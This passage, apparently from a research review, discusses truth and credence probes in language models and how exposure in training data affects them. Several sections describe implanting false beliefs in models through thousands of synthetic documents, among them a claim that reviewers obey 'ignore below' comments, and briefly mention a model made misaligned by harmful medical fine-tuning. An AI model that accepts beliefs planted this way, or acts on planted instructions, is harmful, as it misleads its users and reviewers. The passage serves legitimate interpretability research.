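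| What the detector uses | LLaMA, associated errors | LLaMA, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activations at the last word | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
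| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

On LLaMA, the scores range from 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated errors but only from 0.48 to 0.69 for associated ones. Each probe was trained on 1,000 errors of the kind it was tested on, so the low scores don't come from a failure to generalise. The sorting explains part of the contrast, because unassociated errors by definition depend less on the subject, and a probe can learn to detect that. But it doesn't explain why probes trained specifically on errors like "Chicago" scored so low.

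The two kinds of error also occur with different subjects. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by page views:

- For the least popular subjects, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors.
- For the most popular subjects, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%.

So about 29% of the errors on popular subjects were of the kind that probes mostly miss, compared with about 1% on obscure ones.

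### Is the Chicago score a mistake?

Suppose the model's credence that Obama was born in Chicago is 0.8, and a probe gives the sentence 0.8. Because the sentence is false, the probe's squared error is 0.64 measured against the truth, but zero measured against the model's credence. If the model had the same credence in its associated errors as in its correct answers, even a perfect credence probe would separate them with an AUROC of only 0.5. An AUROC near 0.5 therefore shows that the probe fails to detect truth, but it isn't evidence that the probe fails to measure credence.

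Two of the paper's other results suggest that the model treats associated errors like correct answers. LLaMA concentrated its probability on a few answers both when it was correct and when it made an associated error, but spread it more widely when it made an unassociated error. Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors. When tested on new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

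Page views make it less certain that the probes measure credence. They contain no information about a model's internal states, but they identified LLaMA's unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did (0.87, against 0.91 to 0.93). A probe that responded only to how famous a subject is would produce much the same pattern, because correct answers and associated errors both tend to involve famous subjects. To tell credence from familiarity, researchers would need a separate measure of how strongly the model believes each answer.

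The size of the activations can't explain much of the difference in probe scores. At the subject's name, activations in the middle layers were only about 5% smaller for unassociated errors than for correct answers. Shrinking a probe's sum by 5%, from 2 to 1.9, lowers its score only from 0.88 to 0.87. The activations also differed in direction. At the last word, activations for unassociated errors were much more similar to one another than activations for the other answers were, probably because they contained little information about the particular subject.

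Even if the model firmly believes that Obama was born in Chicago, its training text may not justify the belief. Passages about his work there make "Obama" and "Chicago" occur together more often, but they are at most weak evidence about his birthplace. A probe for justified credence should therefore give "Obama was born in Chicago" a low score.

True claims that sound false can help test whether a probe responds to truth or to how true a claim sounds. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned from the examples only how true claims sound would do badly on this test. During pre-training, the models switched back and forth between following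 what is true and following what sounds true, instead of steadily improving. The experiment used prompts, not probes, but a probe could be tested on the same statements, and its results might also depend on how far the model was through training.

### Rewording a statement

A belief that Rabat is in Morocco shouldn't depend on the wording of the statement. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements from four datasets and tested whether ten models still represented the true ones differently from the false ones. They added typos and stray punctuation, inserted negations, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged some into Yoda's word order ("Much to learn, you still have").

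They used a linear probe, a small non-linear probe, and P(True), which is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether a statement is true. They trained new probes on each set of altered statements, so a poor result can't come from a probe trained only on the original wording.

To estimate how unfamiliar the altered text was, Haller and colleagues used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

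Less predictable text has a higher perplexity. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, for example, the perplexity is 20. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, a text's perplexity correlated strongly with how often its word sequences occurred in that data.

On Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, all three methods began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B and got worse as perplexity rose. Most of the other models declined similarly, although the slope ranged from −0.07 (nearly flat) for Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. On exam questions, the probes deteriorated at least as fast when Haller and colleagues kept only the questions the model had answered correctly in their original form.

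A typo doesn't make a true statement less true, so sensitivity to typos is a defect in a probe for ground truth. It is more defensible in a credence probe. Suppose a reader is 95% sure of a claim but thinks there is a one-in-five chance of having misread the garbled sentence, in which case the reader has no idea whether it is true. The reader's credence in the sentence should then be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. The model's own judgments also got worse. On Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, P(True) fell faster than either probe, with a slope of −0.64 against about −0.45, so the probes may partly have been reflecting real uncertainty.

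That explanation doesn't work for the largest Llama model. The non-linear probe deteriorated much faster in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the smaller ones, but P(True) became slightly more robust with size. The large model could evidently still judge some statements that the probe could no longer classify correctly. The probe uses the activation at only one position and layer, and the model may use information from others.

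Uncertainty also does not easily explain why translation hurt the non-linear probe, since translation had no measurable effect on perplexity. Machine translation may have garbled a few statements, but a model that finds the French text predictable should usually understand it. If a probe can read a claim in English but not in French, then either the model's belief is tied to one language or the probe is reading something narrower than belief. Both possibilities count against a single representation of belief that a probe can read in any language.

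The results for negation were more encouraging. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that probes trained on affirmative sentences did worse than chance on negated ones, but the non-linear probes that Haller and colleagues trained on negated sentences did about as well as those trained on the original sentences. So the models do represent whether a negated statement is true, and the earlier probes failed because of what they had learned.

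Haller and colleagues compared subjects in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and found no tendency for rewording to do less damage in subjects that the training text covers better. We might expect such a tendency if exposure makes a model's knowledge firmer. The probe held up well on sociology and marketing. It was also fairly robust on electrical engineering, even though those questions had a high perplexity before any rewording. Its performance fell sharply on US history questions, which were more familiar to the model. Haller and colleagues infer that more frequent and varied occurrences in the training text do little to make knowledge robust.

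This inference seems too strong, because a question's perplexity measures how familiar its wording is, not how often the training text asserts the answer. The world history questions also deteriorated sharply, but they tend to be long, and long sentences sometimes went with less robust results. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that probes are most reliable where the text looks most familiar.

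### Training on a falsehood

Famous and obscure subjects differ in many ways besides exposure. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing a falsehood and training a model on documents that assert it, as Slocum and colleagues did with 24 claims.

They trained a linear probe on 200 ordinary true and false statements about facts such as whether a Colombian airline is a company. They then applied it to multiple-choice questions with the implanted falsehood and the truth as the two answers. The strict test was whether the probe scored the falsehood as true and the truth as false. It did so for most of the claims but not for the most blatant falsehoods.

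So exposure can make a probe score a falsehood as true. Entity popularity doesn't explain this result. Thousands of documents about Roman concrete make its name more familiar in both answers, so a probe that responded to familiar names should have raised both scores. The result may still depend on the format. When Slocum and colleagues wrote the same claims as short chats, the inversion was weaker, and the probe often scored the false version higher even in a model that had not been trained on it.

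A probe that scores an implanted claim as true may be measuring the model's belief correctly, since these models mostly used the claims and defended them. But the same probes scored most falsehoods as true when Slocum and colleagues only asserted them in a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), and models often abandoned these prompted claims when challenged. When the researchers told the models that they had been trained on false information and should examine what they believed, the probes' truth scores fell more for prompted claims than for trained ones. The probes seem to detect what a model accepts in its current context, which may differ from what it would maintain under scrutiny.

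Training a model on 40,000 documents that assert a claim may not make it believe the claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether a trained model believes an implanted claim is much the same problem as checking any other belief. An implanted claim is therefore a good test of a credence probe only if the model's behaviour independently indicates that it believes the claim.

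Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained a different kind of probe, which they call adversarial, with the implanted falsehoods labelled false. They trained each probe on 59 topics and tested it on a sixtieth. The probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended.

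The adversarial probes were trained to separate the implanted falsehoods from truths, so they could use any property that distinguished the two, whatever the model believed. Their catching a claim therefore doesn't mean that the model disbelieved it. Slocum and colleagues analyzed one such probe and found that it responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and to whether something was normal or surprising. Their synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been detecting the documents' writing style. The standard probe, which was trained on ordinary facts, is probably the better guide to credence here, even though it is worse at identifying the falsehoods.

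### How many documents does it take?

Slocum and colleagues also varied exposure, training models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents and measuring the effect through the models' answers. The false beliefs typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and further documents helped most in implanting the least plausible claims. The probability the original model assigned to a false answer explained about 60% of the variation in how well training implanted it. This resembles Bayesian updating, in which a claim with lower starting odds needs more evidence to reach the same credence.

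The effect of repeating documents was less rational. For the more plausible claims, Slocum and colleagues could use far fewer different documents without weakening the belief, as long as they trained the model on each one more times. Rereading a document should add nothing for a reader who has already taken it in. Having many different documents mattered more for implausible claims, such as the claim that programmers commonly write an "ignore below" comment that reviewers then obey. Replacing 40,000 documents with about 20 passes over 2,000 cut belief in that claim from 80% to 50%.

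With the total held at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document also made models much more likely to apply a claim in related reasoning, though it made little difference to their answers to direct questions about the claim. A model can therefore learn to repeat a claim from many similar documents without fully connecting it to the rest of what it has learned, and testing a probe only on the bare statement might not reveal this.

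When Slocum and colleagues trained models on the synthetic documents alone, the models also began bringing up the implanted topics in loosely related conversations. They sometimes named the implanted topic when asked for something false they had recently learned, and did so about equally often when asked for something true. This behavior reflects familiarity with the topic, not a judgment about whether the claim is true. Mixing in web pages and starting each synthetic document with a fixed marker removed most of this effect while leaving the beliefs largely intact. The standard probes were applied to models trained with both changes, so their scores probably reflect more than how readily the models brought up the topic.

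Familiarity and belief are hard to separate completely. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that using fewer documents, or diluting them with unrelated text, reduced the bias in a model's activations towards the implanted topic. These changes also affected how far the model adopted the false claim. Reducing exposure to make a claim less familiar may therefore also reduce the model's belief in it.

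### Belief after one mention

If models can adopt a claim they have seen only once, belief doesn't always require repetition. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to produce such cases by training Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts. Before each document, they stated its false fact in a labelled field in the prompt. They then used that field for falsehoods the model had never seen in training.

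The original model acted on such a claim, without mentioning that it came from the prompt, in 9% of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training with 100 false facts and to 86% with 10,000. The model had learned to accept whatever the field contained, so it accepted new claims without repeated exposure to them.

Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation in the model's middle layers into the words it makes the model more likely to output. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. The lens isn't trained on statements labelled true and false, so unlike a truth probe, it can't have learned to detect some other property of those statements instead of truth.

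These words appeared often when the original model processed a false claim from the field, but the newly trained model processed false claims much as it did true ones. Models trained in the usual way on documents about a single falsehood showed no sign of rejecting that falsehood, but they did show signs of rejecting others. The newly trained model showed more signs of treating a false statement as false when the same statement was placed elsewhere in the system prompt. It seems to have learned to trust a particular source, and this mattered more than how often it had seen the claim.

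The absence of words such as "wrong" is weaker evidence of belief than a positive sign would be, because those words would also be absent if the model never assessed the claim. The newly trained model also gave up its claims under pressure more readily than models trained on thousands of documents about them. It may have accepted the claims with less conviction, or only for the purposes of the conversation.

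### Claims that people used to believe

A claim can also appear many times in a model's training data without the model believing it. Modern books often mention the luminiferous aether, usually as a theory that physicists abandoned. Sturgeon and colleagues used such claims to test whether playing Darwin or another historical character changes what a model represents as true.

They tried several ways of creating the characters in Llama 3.3 70B. A system prompt was enough to make the model identify itself as the character every time. For all 15 characters, prompting and fine-tuning raised the probe's scores for falsehoods the character would have believed, relative to falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected. But the effect was small, and the probe still didn't classify the outdated beliefs as true.

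After fine-tuning, these outdated beliefs averaged 0.43 on the scale from 0 for ordinary falsehoods to 1 for ordinary truths, while truths that the character would have accepted averaged 0.86. The training had raised the outdated beliefs by only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above ordinary falsehoods. Long exposure might explain this, but we can't tell from the average alone, because these claims also sound more plausible than most falsehoods and the chat format shifts the scores.

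The low scores agreed fairly well with how the fine-tuned models responded when challenged. The models defended 65% of the truths that their characters would have accepted, 14% of the falsehoods those characters would have believed, and under 1% of the falsehoods the characters would have rejected. They often withdrew an outdated claim while still speaking in character. The probe was a better guide than their initial statements to which claims these models would defend.

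The agreement was much weaker after a longer procedure called Open Character Training, which teaches a model a character's voice and worldview from a written account. Models trained this way defended 62% of the outdated beliefs, while the model misaligned by harmful medical advice defended a slightly smaller share of false statements. Yet the probe scores for the outdated beliefs rose by only 0.12, less than half the misaligned model's increase for claims about historical atrocities. The probe may have missed part of a real change in belief, or the models may have learned to stay in character when challenged.

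Other evidence suggests that some of the change was real. The character-trained models denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. A probe retrained on their activations gave those facts lower scores, but the original probe didn't detect the drop. Character training had rotated the direction that separates true from false statements, so a probe trained beforehand could no longer reliably measure the change.

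Medical training raised the misaligned model's scores most for falsehoods about those atrocities, which is also evidence that scores can rise without added exposure to a claim. Sturgeon and colleagues trained character models with the same method and the same number of examples (4,000 in one comparison and 7,000 in another), and the character models' scores rose less in both comparisons.

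## What should a probe report about facts the model has rarely seen?

A language model may have read a single passage about a small town, or none at all. A probe for ground truth should give the right answer about the town if the activations contain it, and abstain otherwise. A probe for credence should report how unsure the model is, so a low score for a true statement can be correct, although the usual tests count it as an error.

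### One town, four possible countries

Suppose a model can infer from the name "Tiztoutine" that the town is in Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia or Libya, but has no information favoring any one of them. Its credence in each of the four statements "Tiztoutine is in [country]" should be 0.25. If a researcher treats scores above 0.5 as "true" and all others as "false", a probe that reads these credences perfectly will classify all four statements as false, including the true one about Morocco.

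Researchers usually test probes on about equal numbers of true and false statements, so they might pair "Tiztoutine is in Morocco" with "Tiztoutine is in Tunisia". The probe would get one of the two right, an accuracy of 50%. On all four statements it would get three right, or 75%, although the model has not changed.

The Brier score, which economists can use to pay people for honest credences, also works as a measure of error. It is the average squared difference between each score and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better:

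One truth and one falsehood: [(1 − 0.25)² + (0 − 0.25)²] / 2 = 0.3125

One truth and three falsehoods: [(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0 − 0.25)²] / 4 = 0.1875

A probe that gave every statement 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25 on both sets. On the balanced set, a probe that accurately reads a sensible credence therefore scores worse than one that ignores the model. The penalty grows with the number of possible answers. For a stranger's birthday, the sensible credence in each date is 1/365, or about 0.003.

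| What the model knows | Statements in the test | Brier score of the sensible credence | Brier score of always saying 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four countries | 1 true, 1 false | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| One of four countries | 1 true, 3 false | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| One of 365 birthdays | 1 true, 1 false | 0.497 | 0.25 |
| One of 365 birthdays | 1 true, 364 false | 0.003 | 0.25 |

The model's credence of 0.25 matches the full set, where a quarter of the statements are true. Half are true in the balanced set, but a bare sentence about Tiztoutine contains no sign of this. The researcher knows the proportion and can correct for it. Balancing the set raised the odds that a statement is true from 1:3 to 1:1, so multiplying the odds of each score by 3 gives the corrected score, which turns 0.25 into 0.5.

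This matters more when the model leans towards the right answer. Suppose it gives Morocco 0.4 and the other three countries 0.2 each. Both scores in the balanced pair are below 0.5, so the probe labels both statements false and its accuracy is still 50%. The correction raises the scores to 0.67 and 0.43, so the probe classifies both statements correctly.

Training a probe on balanced data causes the opposite problem. If half of the training statements about unfamiliar towns are true, the probe does best by giving each one a score of 0.5. Its four scores for Tiztoutine then add up to 2, although the town can be in only one country, and each score is twice the model's credence. Balanced training sets are common. For example, the city sentences without "not" in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) include 1,392 true ones and 1,358 false ones.

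### Low credence, even credence and no belief

A model with a credence of 0.25 that Tiztoutine is in Morocco has a credence of 0.75 that it isn't. The 0.25 credence is low, but it reflects some knowledge, since the model has narrowed the location down to four countries.

Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, which nobody could know. Neither "even" nor "odd" seems more likely, so a good credence probe would give each about 0.5. Researchers can check that the two scores add up to 1 without knowing the answer.

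A model might have no belief about a claim, for instance because it has never encountered the names in it. An ordinary linear probe can't report this, because it gives every statement a score between 0 and 1. If the activation contains nothing relevant, the score may well be close to 0.5. But as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note, a score of 0.5 could also mean that the model is unsure, or that the probe can't separate true statements from false ones in that region of activation space.

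The model's behaviour might distinguish an even credence from no belief. A model with an even credence about the stars should accept a bet on either answer at slightly better than even odds and refuse both at slightly worse odds, however the researcher words the question. If the model has no belief, its choices might depend on the wording.

### A probe with a third answer

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that can classify a statement as true, false or neither. They define a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it enough to meet a threshold, false if that knowledge supports its negation enough to meet a threshold, and neither if both fall short.

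On this definition, a statement can count as "neither" even when the model has a belief about it. If both thresholds are 0.7, a credence of 0.25 in "Tiztoutine is in Morocco" makes the statement count as false for the model, because its negation has a credence of 0.75. If the thresholds are 0.9, the same credence makes the statement count as neither. The claim about the stars also counts as neither, even if the model has a definite credence of 0.5.

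To train the probe, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad needed statements that a model could not have learned anything about. They made up names that occur neither in the real world nor in fiction and used them in sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They did the same for medicines and word definitions.

Their method also looks at every token in a sentence instead of only the last. "The city of Riga is in" cannot be true or false until the next word completes it, so training searches from that word onward for the tokens that best indicate the answer. It then trains three linear classifiers, one each to separate true, false and invented statements from the rest, and combines them into three probabilities that add up to 1. Conformal prediction then replaces these with a set of possible labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The answer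 is confident if the set has one label and uncertain if it has several.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared this probe with others on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They added conformal prediction so the two-way probes could abstain, but these probes still often confidently classified invented statements as true or false. Both three-way probes they tried did much better, and the one that used all the tokens transferred best between statements about cities, medicines and words.

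The directions for "true" and "false" were also far from exact opposites. A measure of how many separate directions the two span averaged 1.93, where 1 would mean they lay on a single line and 2 would mean they were perpendicular and equally long. A low score on the "true" direction therefore doesn't imply a high score on the "false" one, and a statement can score low on both.

It is less clear what the third signal represents. Statements about real towns are all labeled "true" or "false", however obscure the town, and only statements about invented towns are labeled "neither". A probe could learn these labels by detecting made-up names. Tiztoutine would then be a hard case, because it is labeled in the same way as Paris, but the model's knowledge of it may be closer to its knowledge of Staakess. Conformal prediction doesn't solve this, because its guarantee applies only to statements like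 the ones it was calibrated on.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also shifted activations along the "true" direction, which raised the probability of the correct word relative to a random one. The increase was larger than when they used the direction from Marks and Tegmark's method of subtracting averages. But the test covered only directions for truth, so it isn't evidence that models use the "neither" signal.

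They acknowledge that the invented statements need further validation and suggest using facts from after a model's training data ends. Researchers could also use nonexistent things with familiar names. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) compiled 100 of these for a different test in *Beyond Questions*, including "International Airport of Andorra" and "U-Bahn Dresden". Every word in these names is common, so a probe that only detects strange strings would not flag them.

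### The balance and the weight of evidence

Even a perfect credence score leaves out how much evidence the credence rests on. Suppose a model has to judge whether the next bus from a town will be late. For one town it has no records. For another it has records of 100 buses, of which 50 were late. If it starts out treating every possible rate of lateness as equally likely, the probability that the next bus will be late is

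(late buses + 1) / (all buses + 2)

This gives 1/2 for the first town and 51/102 = 1/2 for the second. If one more bus is late in each town, the probability rises to 2/3 in the first but only to 52/103, or 0.505, in the second.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of evidence, which is how strongly it favours a claim over its negation, from its weight, which is how much relevant evidence there is. Keynes called weight the "weight of argument", and Peden (2018) keeps that term because lawyers use "weight of evidence" to mean the balance. The philosopher James Joyce argues that a credence based on more evidence tends to be more stable when new evidence arrives. Brian Skyrms called this stability "resilience".

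However, a credence can be resilient even when the weight of evidence behind it is low. A credence of 0.5 that the number of stars is even is extremely resilient, because nothing short of an exact count would change it, yet we have no evidence about which answer is right. Some philosophers represent limited evidence by a range of probabilities, such as 0.1 to 0.6, instead of a single number, but Peden raises several objections to using such ranges to measure weight.

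A probe that outputs one number can report only the balance. To estimate resilience, a researcher could add a contrary passage to the prompt and measure how far the score moves. Some evidence suggests that resilience grows with exposure. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models with up to a billion parameters on English Wikipedia, after marking which person, place or thing each passage mentions. The marking covers indirect mentions such as "the team" and distinguishes Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team. They found that the more often two names had occurred together in training, the harder it was for a contrary statement in the prompt to override a fact connecting them.

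Gottesman and colleagues counted these passages, so their results are better evidence about exposure than results based on page views. A passage can mention two things together without asserting the claim in question, but this count is much closer to claim frequency than a count of either name. The count also strongly predicted accuracy. Their models correctly answered 7.4% of a set of factual questions, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often occurred together. OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on far more text, scored 13.9% and 74%.

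### Do unfamiliar statements destabilise beliefs?

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) examines belief stability in 21 open models, again using statements about cities, medicines and words. It compares fictional statements, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", with invented ones that no model should have seen.

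The prompting experiment recorded which true statements a model accepted, first with the question alone and then with 100 fictional or invented statements placed before it as supposed truths. The retraction rate is the share of initially accepted truths that the model no longer accepted the second time. For example, if it accepted 1,000 truths at first and then stopped accepting 510 of them, the rate would be 0.51. The table gives the median rates for cities and words, where the pattern was strongest.

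| Statements placed in the prompt | Cities | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with spelling patterns like real names | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, with spelling patterns like fictional names | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, and true within the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Invented statements disturbed the models' answers more than fictional ones did. But Dies and colleagues varied how familiar the statements in the prompt were, not how familiar the truths that the models gave up were, so the result doesn't establish that models hold obscure beliefs less firmly. A model that reads 100 statements about places like Norminsk may also treat the next question as part of an invented world. The study counted the answer "neither true nor false" as a retraction, so some of the models may have changed how they interpreted the question without changing any belief.

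Their analysis of which truths the models retracted is more relevant to obscure facts. Rare concepts, such as ptomaine and nard, were a recurring theme among the retracted truths for 15 of the 21 models, and technical terms were a theme for 12. This analysis was exploratory, and another language model proposed the themes.

Dies and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment with the three-way probe. They relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true, retrained the probe, and checked how often it stopped classifying real truths as true. These retraction rates stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for words. Such low rates aren't evidence that the models' beliefs were firm, because relabelling changes the probe and not the model. The experiment measures how far the boundary between the probe's categories moves when its training labels change.

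Dies and colleagues didn't count exposure either. They reasonably assumed that Bikini Bottom had appeared in the models' training data and Norminsk had not, and they checked this using the probabilities the models assigned to the names. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate familiarity from other differences between the groups.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't read them can't work them out. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, calculated how often a model should get such facts wrong, using an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them give a birthday that appears only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source will give birthdays that aren't in the collection.

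If a model learns to write text like its training text, about 20% of its birthday statements will therefore be about birthdays it hasn't read. It can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so almost all of those statements will be false. As *Innovation* (2026) restates the result, a calibrated model's rate of such errors roughly equals the share of facts missing from its training text.

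Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". In their simplified setting, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 0.2, E = 364 wrong dates and N = 100 million examples, a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%.

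The argument uses the number of facts that appear once in the training text to indicate how many other facts the text left out. It doesn't imply that models must be wrong about the facts that appear once, since a model could memorise all of them. A truth probe may therefore find the right answer to a question that the text answered once. If the text never gave a person's birthday, the model's activations can't contain it, and the probe should abstain.

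Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for errors about arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear several times, such as the titles of published articles. Real models do get such facts wrong, and they suggest limited capacity may be the reason. The argument also assumes that all the unread alternatives are about equally likely. This assumption is reasonable for birthdays but less so for towns, whose names often give clues to their location. *Innovation* describes a weaker assumption that lets the probabilities differ by a limited factor.

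A model can make these errors and still have sensible credences. If it gives each date a credence of 1/365, it is perfectly calibrated about a stranger's birthday, but if it has to write down a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes this as a tension between calibration and avoiding falsehoods on rare facts. Kalai and colleagues remark that it would be unnatural for a model to say it is "1/365 certain" of a date. A credence probe should nevertheless report 1/365, even for the date the model has just written.

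Their proof uses a test with equal numbers of valid statements and random errors, like the balanced sets for probes. But they classify a statement as valid only if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible errors, which is 1/364 for birthdays. A threshold of 0.5 would reject a birthday that the model gave a probability of 0.3, even though that is more than 100 times chance.

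### Confident errors about obscure subjects

Many models don't express the uncertainty this argument would lead us to expect. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 22,267 factual questions to five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, testing each before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They counted an error as confident if the model gave the words of its answer an average probability of at least 0.95.

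Confident errors were rare before post-training and 10 to 35 times as common afterwards. In Qwen3-8B, for example, they rose from 50 to 1,768. They were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month, so they largely concern obscure subjects.

An answer's average token probability can be 0.95 when the model's credence in the whole answer is lower. Huang and colleagues use the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which long names can inflate. Suppose a model gives the first token of a five-token name a probability of 0.8 and, once it has written that token, gives each of the others a probability of 1. The whole name has a probability of 0.8, but the geometric mean is 0.8 to the power of 1/5, or about 0.956, so the answer counts as confident.

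The format of the question also affected the number of confident errors. In a separate comparison, post-training and the usual chat format together raised LLaMA-3-8B's confident errors from 18 to 637, but the same post-trained model made only 108 without the chat format. Qwen3-8B's rose from 92 to 924, and were 378 without the chat format. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' parameters, but in these two models most of it disappeared when the chat format was removed. In Mistral-7B, a little over half of the errors remained.

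Still, many of the errors were stable. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question, the models repeated the same wrong name in 68% of cases. If a model also acted on such an answer, for example by accepting bets on it, a credence probe should give it a high score. The probability of the words alone doesn't show that the model would act on them, because post-training might teach a model to answer decisively without changing what it would bet on.

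Reading an earlier layer doesn't obviously reveal hidden doubt. Huang and colleagues translated the activations at each layer of Mistral-7B into probabilities for the next word. The wrong answer was barely more probable than the alternatives until the last 15% of the layers. But confident correct answers also emerged late, so the spread of probabilities in the middle layers doesn't show that the model doubted the wrong ones. A trained probe might find a difference that this translation misses.

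### When should a probe abstain?

Cheang and colleagues found that activations often contain a sign that a model has learned little about a subject. A truth probe could use this sign to determine when not to answer.

Whether a probe gets a better score by abstaining depends on the scoring rule. Suppose it is given 100 statements about obscure towns to classify, half of them true. The activations contain the answer for 40 statements, and on the other 60 the probe can only guess. If it classifies everything, it gets about 70 right and 30 wrong. If it abstains on the 60, it gets 40 right and none wrong, which is a lower score under plain accuracy because abstentions earn no credit.

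Kalai and colleagues make the same complaint about tests of language models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark every answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so the probe that guesses would score 70 − 30 × 9 = −200 and the one that abstains would score 40.

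To use this rule, researchers need to know how reliable a probe's scores are on obscure statements. This means calibrating the probe on obscure facts they can check in a reference work, even if the model can't answer questions about them.

A model's failure to state a fact is weak evidence that its activations don't contain it. In September and October 2026, Giordano and Razniewski asked 20 models to list what they knew about subjects chosen at random from Wikipedia, then compared the lists with each subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents. Gemini 3 Flash stated the largest share of the facts in these sources, 35%, but only 39% of its statements were supported. GPT-5 Nano was the most precise, with 83% of its statements supported, but it stated only 9% of the facts. Some of the unsupported statements may have been true, because the documents were only a sample of the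 web.

The models had probably never learned some of the missing facts, but they may have left out others because their confidence was too low or because the prompt didn't call for them. A truth probe could test these explanations by scoring the omitted facts alongside matching falsehoods. If it separated the facts from the falsehoods, the activations would contain information that the model had left out of its output.

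How often a model declines to answer also varies with its training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the same research, reports that o4-mini abstained on 1% of a set of short factual questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%. These rates don't measure the models' credences, because the decision to answer also depends on the penalty for a mistake. Under the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a model with a credence of 0.8 in its answer should give it when the penalty is 1 point, because the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It should decline when the penalty is 9 points, because the expected score is then 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.

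A credence probe should report 0.8 in both cases. It should report a credence even when the model is uncertain, such as 0.25 for each of Tiztoutine's four possible countries. It should abstain only where the model has no credence, or where the researcher has found that the probe can't read the credence.

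## Can the effect of frequency be removed from a probe, and when should it be?

A researcher who thinks exposure is distorting a truth probe can change the probe's training statements or adjust its scores afterwards. Either approach removes only one particular quantity, such as the popularity of a name or the probability of a sentence, rather than frequency in general. It also removes any information about truth or belief that the quantity carried.

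### Matching statements on frequency

Suppose a training set has 1,000 true statements, 800 of them about popular subjects, and 1,000 false ones, 300 of them about popular subjects. A probe can do fairly well on this set just by recognising popular subjects, because 73% of the statements about them are true, compared with 22% of the statements about obscure subjects. To match the true and false groups, the researcher keeps 300 statements about popular subjects and 200 about obscure ones from each group. Half of the statements about each kind of subject are now true, so popularity no longer helps to predict the label.

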